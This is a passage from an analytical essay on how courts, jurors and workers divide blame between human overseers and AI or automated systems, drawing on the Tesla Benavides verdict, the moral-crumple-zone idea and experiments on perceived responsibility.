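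The jury may have reasoned differently. Courts consider blameworthiness as well as causation, but the ordinary Shapley value leaves out blameworthiness. A weighted version, which Ferey and Dehez also consider, can include it by assigning the more blameworthy party a larger share of any damage that required both parties. If the crash required both McGee and the defects, and the jury thought his conduct was about twice as bad as Tesla's, his weighted share is also about 67%. Both calculations fit the verdict, but they rest on different assumptions about whether a safer car would have prevented the crash.

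The formula would therefore be most useful for making a court state its assumptions. A judge would have to say what each party would have caused alone and how much worse one party's conduct was. Two judges who reached different results could then identify which assumptions they disagreed on. They would still have to estimate the counterfactuals from weak evidence and choose the weights themselves, so the precise result might give a false impression of accuracy.

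### Whether one cause can be greater than another

Under the Restatement, juries consider the "strength" of a causal connection, which suggests that causation comes in degrees. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman defends this idea and argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to it. On this view, joint and several liability is unfair when it makes a defendant pay for more than he contributed, so Tesla should owe only its own part even if McGee could pay nothing.

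Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that causation doesn't come in degrees. If she is right, a person's conduct either was a cause of the harm or wasn't, and something else must explain why some causes seem greater than others.

Suppose it takes 100 litres of a chemical to poison a river, and one factory releases 90 litres and another releases 10. Most people would say the first factory contributed more. Someone who rejects degrees of causation can reply that it released more of the chemical but was no more a cause of the poisoning, since the river would have been safe if either factory had released nothing. In *Benavides*, there is no common quantity to compare. If a safer design and an attentive driver would each have prevented the crash, it is hard to say what would make the driver twice as much of a cause as the design.

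If Sartorio is right, courts can still use percentages, but they would have to interpret them differently. The 67% could reflect how badly McGee behaved, how likely the crash was with a safer car, or what seems a fair division of the bill, all of which are reasonable grounds for a payment. It can be read as a measure of how much of the crash McGee caused only if Kaiserman is right. An auditor who wants to know how much an overseer contributed should therefore be wary of using court percentages as data, because the philosophical dispute is unresolved and juries don't say which interpretation they meant.

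### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human when a complex automated system fails. She calls an operator who takes the blame despite having only limited control a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead "protects the integrity of the technological system."

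One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent it a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Another example is the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. They had to take over suddenly in a confusing emergency, after automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude. In both cases, she argues, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over the design that had made those mistakes likely.

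Her argument is persuasive about operators who could not have done much better, but it doesn't show that every operator who takes most of the blame has been treated unfairly. McGee had more control than the Air France pilots, since he could have kept his eyes on the road and his foot off the accelerator. To show that his 67% share was too high, we would need some idea of the right figure, and the law has no agreed method for finding it.

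The verdict also shows that a maker can be held liable even when a human is at the controls. Marquette University Law School concludes that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. But one verdict is limited evidence, and Fortune notes that courts had dismissed many similar cases or Tesla had settled them before trial. The European rule protects bystanders more reliably, because a maker there can't use the overseer's fault to lower a victim's compensation.

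Companies reply that liability for other people's misuse discourages safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the claimants faulted Tesla for omitting some features only because it had included others, and that Tesla might therefore have been less exposed to lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance. Discouraging these systems would do serious harm if they save lives. But they can also make drivers less attentive, particularly if a system's name exaggerates what it can do, so adding one may create a risk that a car without it lacks. A trial about one crash can't establish whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes across all its users.

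Another reply is that organisations sometimes put a person in charge so that somebody will be accountable. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists this among the purposes a human can serve. This is defensible if the person has the time, information and authority to prevent harm. Otherwise, the organisation has deliberately made the person a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for harm they were not equipped to prevent.

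Employees are less exposed to liability in civil cases than Elish's metaphor may suggest, because the employer normally pays their share. An agency that made Ann sign denials she hadn't read would have to pay her 60% share itself. But an employer can't take over the loss of a professional licence or a criminal conviction like that of the Uber safety driver.

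## How people judge the overseer's share

Real jurors don't explain the percentages they assign, so experimenters give people different versions of a story and compare their answers. The versions differ in one fact, such as whether the AI detected an error. Some researchers have also compared people's opinions of the overseer's share with a calculated share.

### A dairy operator with a score of zero

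In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the ResQu score to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that one of 30 milk containers is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor gives this signal for a container that still holds milk. An operator who trusts the signal ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. He can climb up and look first, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

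Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty was right 90% of the time. Even when an operator's memory contradicts an alert, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. In that case, flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, and checking about 748. An operator who minimises costs should therefore always flush after an alert, so the alert determines what he does and his score is 0.

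Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five staff members, who rated the operator's responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100%. In the first, the operator acted on an alert and flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, at a loss of 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar ratings, but a control-room operator gave him little responsibility. In the second, the alert was more plausible and the loss was 2,000 shekels, and the supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him only partly responsible. In the third, he checked the container, found that the alert was right and delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the five approved, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the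 delay. An operator there could expect some blame whether he trusted the alert or not.

Douer and colleagues call these five opinions anecdotal. The staff may also have had a point about the first incident, because the score of 0 is based on an average over all alerts. A full container normally lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is more likely than most to be false. Given the dairy's costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. The supervisor said the operator could have called him, an option the calculation leaves out.

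### Actors and observers

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) reports a more systematic comparison with 60 engineering students in 30 pairs. One student in each pair, the actor, did the inspection task from the 2019 ResQu experiments, accepting or rejecting items with a classifier's help. The observer sat behind the actor and watched. Each pair saw 100 trials with a classifier as sensitive as the actor and 100 with a much more sensitive one. Both students then answered questions about the actor's contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

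| Classifier | Ideal ResQu score | Measured ResQu score | Actors' rating of their contribution | Observers' rating of the actors' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sensitive as the actor | 69% | 81% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Much more sensitive | 12% | 49% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Observers' ratings of the actors' contribution changed less with the quality of the classifier than the actors' own ratings did, by 1.1 points compared with 2.0. The observers did not give the actors more responsibility overall, and rated their contribution higher than the actors did only with the better classifier. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may similarly blame users who were right to trust a superior system. But these actors trusted it too little, as the students in the 2019 experiments had, so observers who thought the actors had contributed a fair amount were right. We still can't tell which group was more accurate,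 because there is no agreed way to convert a rating of 3.1 into a percentage.

The actors also rated their own ability above that of the weaker classifier, although the two were equal. Observers who saw that classifier first did not rate the actors above it. An overseer and her manager could watch the same mistakes and disagree about whether she or the AI was the weaker partner.

### Felt responsibility when an AI removes options

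In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel when an AI limits what they can do. They had 274 people watch videos from an autonomous delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions on offer or reject them all. One group could choose from six actions. For the others, an AI blocked the least suitable ones and left four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

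Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. We calculate from the published test statistic that the number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings, a large effect. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly, and ratings of the AI's changed only slightly, so participants did not clearly shift responsibility to either.

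Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so how responsible participants felt did not match how much they could have affected it. However, those with several options had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the gap. Accuracy improved only when the AI left participants a single action. The safest design was therefore also the one in which overseers felt least responsible, so a company may have to choose between safety and overseers' sense of responsibility.

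### Outsiders' judgements as the AI does more

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three versions of a fictional legal decision. In every version, the result was inappropriate because mitigating information had received too little weight. Participants rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI each were, from 1 to 7.

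| The AI's role | The human's role | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation | Could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

People evidently assign the human less responsibility when the AI does most of the work. But the versions also differ in the reviewer's authority and chances to intervene, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The participants were all between 18 and 35, and none was a legal expert. We also can't infer from the ratings how people would judge Ann, because the third reviewer did his limited job, while Ann is supposed to review each claim and doesn't open the file.

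People can assign more responsibility to someone who has a duty to supervise an AI. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Adding a nominal reviewer could therefore create a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

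### Drivers and automated cars that both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether people treat human and machine errors alike. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. One was the main driver, and the other was supposed to intervene if the first made a mistake.

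When the main driver was right and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. The results differed when the main driver stayed on a fatal course and the second failed to intervene, so that both were at fault. Participants then gave the human higher ratings than the machine or its maker in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied greatly:

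| Study | Participants | Material | Extra points for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Descriptions of a choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

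The last study is the best guide to an American jury pool, and it found only a small difference. Participants gave the machine about 66 points and the human about 69, which would be close to an equal split if we converted the ratings into shares. The *Benavides* jury gave the driver, McGee, 67% of the fault, but his conduct was worse than a simple failure to intervene.

The presence of a human made a larger difference to how people judged the machine. In the second study, a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian received a rating of 75.6 points. When a human was supposed to be monitoring the car and also failed to act, the machine's rating fell to 59.5, although the machine had made the same mistake. Awad and colleagues therefore expect juries to put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggest that legislators may need to set safety standards. They did not repeat the comparison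 with the representative sample, where the effect might also have been smaller.

Other researchers have found no bias against humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using cases from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. When they blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less. However, people may apply norms that a driver cannot meet. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* finds that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid, which supports Elish's account.

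### Mock jurors and radiologists

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what jurors learned about an AI that had examined the same scan:

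| What the jurors read | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, yet the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist ranged from a third to three quarters. Some of this variation is reasonable. If the AI found the bleeding, the bleeding was probably visible on the scan, and if the AI missed it too, it may have been hard to see. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often the AI is wrong, because an AI that flags nearly every scan would have flagged this one even if it showed no bleeding.

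Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who were given the error rates did judge radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly. Bernstein's explanation fits the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because the radiologist in that version had agreed with the AI. Those jurors may instead have concluded that the AI's negative results were usually right, so relying on one was reasonable.

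Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how the same group then varied the way the radiologist had worked. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist had wrongly dismissed the warning. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other they read it both before and after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist had read it twice.

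Jurors gave the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, even though that opinion was wrong both times. A hospital that adopted double reading to reduce its legal risk would not necessarily make its radiologists more accurate. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, physicians who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's caught fewer errors once the AI was failing.

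Participants read short cases and did not hear opposing lawyers or a judge's instructions, so the percentages are poor forecasts of real verdicts. The differences between versions are still good evidence of which facts matter to people.

### How the expectation of blame changes decisions

Overseers can anticipate such judgements. Baird says that radiologists, like officials who follow a risk score to protect themselves, have an incentive not to disagree with AI. Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. If a radiologist follows a doubtful flag for this reason, the log will show agreement with the AI, whatever the radiologist thought of the scan.

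*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of a similar effect in about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases. Judges there could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law did not change how the algorithm calculated risk, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason.

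The recommendation applied to risk scores below 14. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often just below this cutoff than just above it, partly because the risk label changed there from "high" to "moderate". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points could overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had done in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she estimates the effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Without the recommendation, 16% of defendants at the cutoff would have received lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

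Albright explains the result with a model in which judges care about criticism. A judge grants lenient bail if:

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct < P(detention) × cost of detention

The left side is the criticism she expects if she is lenient and the defendant misses court or is arrested again, and the right side is the criticism she expects if she requires money and the defendant stays in jail. Suppose the probabilities of these outcomes are 15% and 50%, and the criticism would be 4 and 1. Her expected criticism is then 0.6 for leniency and 0.5 for requiring money, so she requires money. If a recommendation lets her share the criticism for misconduct and reduces her part to 3, the expected criticism for leniency falls to 0.45 and she releases the defendant, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

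If recommendations mattered only as information, this one should have had little effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Albright's results are consistent with the blame explanation, but she did not measure criticism or the fear of it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because it was easier than giving a reason.

The law changed how much the judges would seem to contribute. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%. An auditor comparing the judges' decisions with the recommendation would therefore find that agreement had risen by the same amount, and might conclude that the judges had become less independent or less attentive, even though they may have been just as good at assessing defendants as before.

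The same could happen to Cara at the benefits agency if her manager started criticising every incorrect override but ignored the errors she let through. Her ability to recognise errors would stay the same, with a d′ of 2.07, but she would demand stronger evidence before overriding, raising her response bias from 0.95 to 1.5. She would catch about 48 of the AI's errors instead of 80, and make about 5 incorrect overrides instead of 20. Her ResQu score would fall from 47% to about 30%, and her correct decisions from 910 to 893. The manager might conclude from the lower score that the agency needs her less, even though his own criticism caused the drop.

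An overseer who feels less responsible may also be less careful. *Check the box!* describes one possible reason that people accept automated advice too readily, which is diffusion of responsibility, where people who share a task feel less responsible for it. If an agency told Ann that her contribution was zero, she might have even less reason to open a file.

### Giving jurors a computed share

Douer and Meyer propose showing people the calculated human share to reduce errors in how they assign responsibility. They have not tested this, and there appears to be no experiment in which jurors received such a figure. The figure might correct jurors' judgement or merely anchor it, since people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

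The nearest evidence is the effect of error rates on the radiology jurors. Anchoring is an unlikely explanation for the change, because an error rate is not an amount of blame that jurors could copy into a verdict. They had to decide what it implied about the radiologist. But the study can't establish that their judgement improved, because the case had no agreed correct verdict.

A computed share carries a greater risk of anchoring because it looks like the percentage that a jury must produce. Jurors who hear that an overseer's share was 12% might settle near 12% without asking what the figure measures. Lawyers could also choose among methods. For one wrongful denial that Ann signed, the claimant's expert could report a degree of responsibility of 1 and Ann's expert a ResQu score of 0. The dairy operator's score of 0 is a reasonable point in his defence, since following the alerts was normally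 the best policy, but Ann's would mislead jurors if they took it to mean she had done nothing wrong.

Researchers could test for anchoring by giving mock jurors the same case with a high figure for the overseer's share, a low figure or no figure, and telling some of them that the figure came from an unrelated case. If the unrelated figure moved verdicts as much as the relevant one, jurors would be anchoring. A second test could describe two overseers with the same score, one who read the file and one who didn't, and check whether jurors judged them differently. Until someone runs such tests, courts would do better to give jurors the AI's error rates and evidence of how often a careful reviewer catches its mistakes. Both bear on whether the overseer acted reasonably, without appearing to settle the question.
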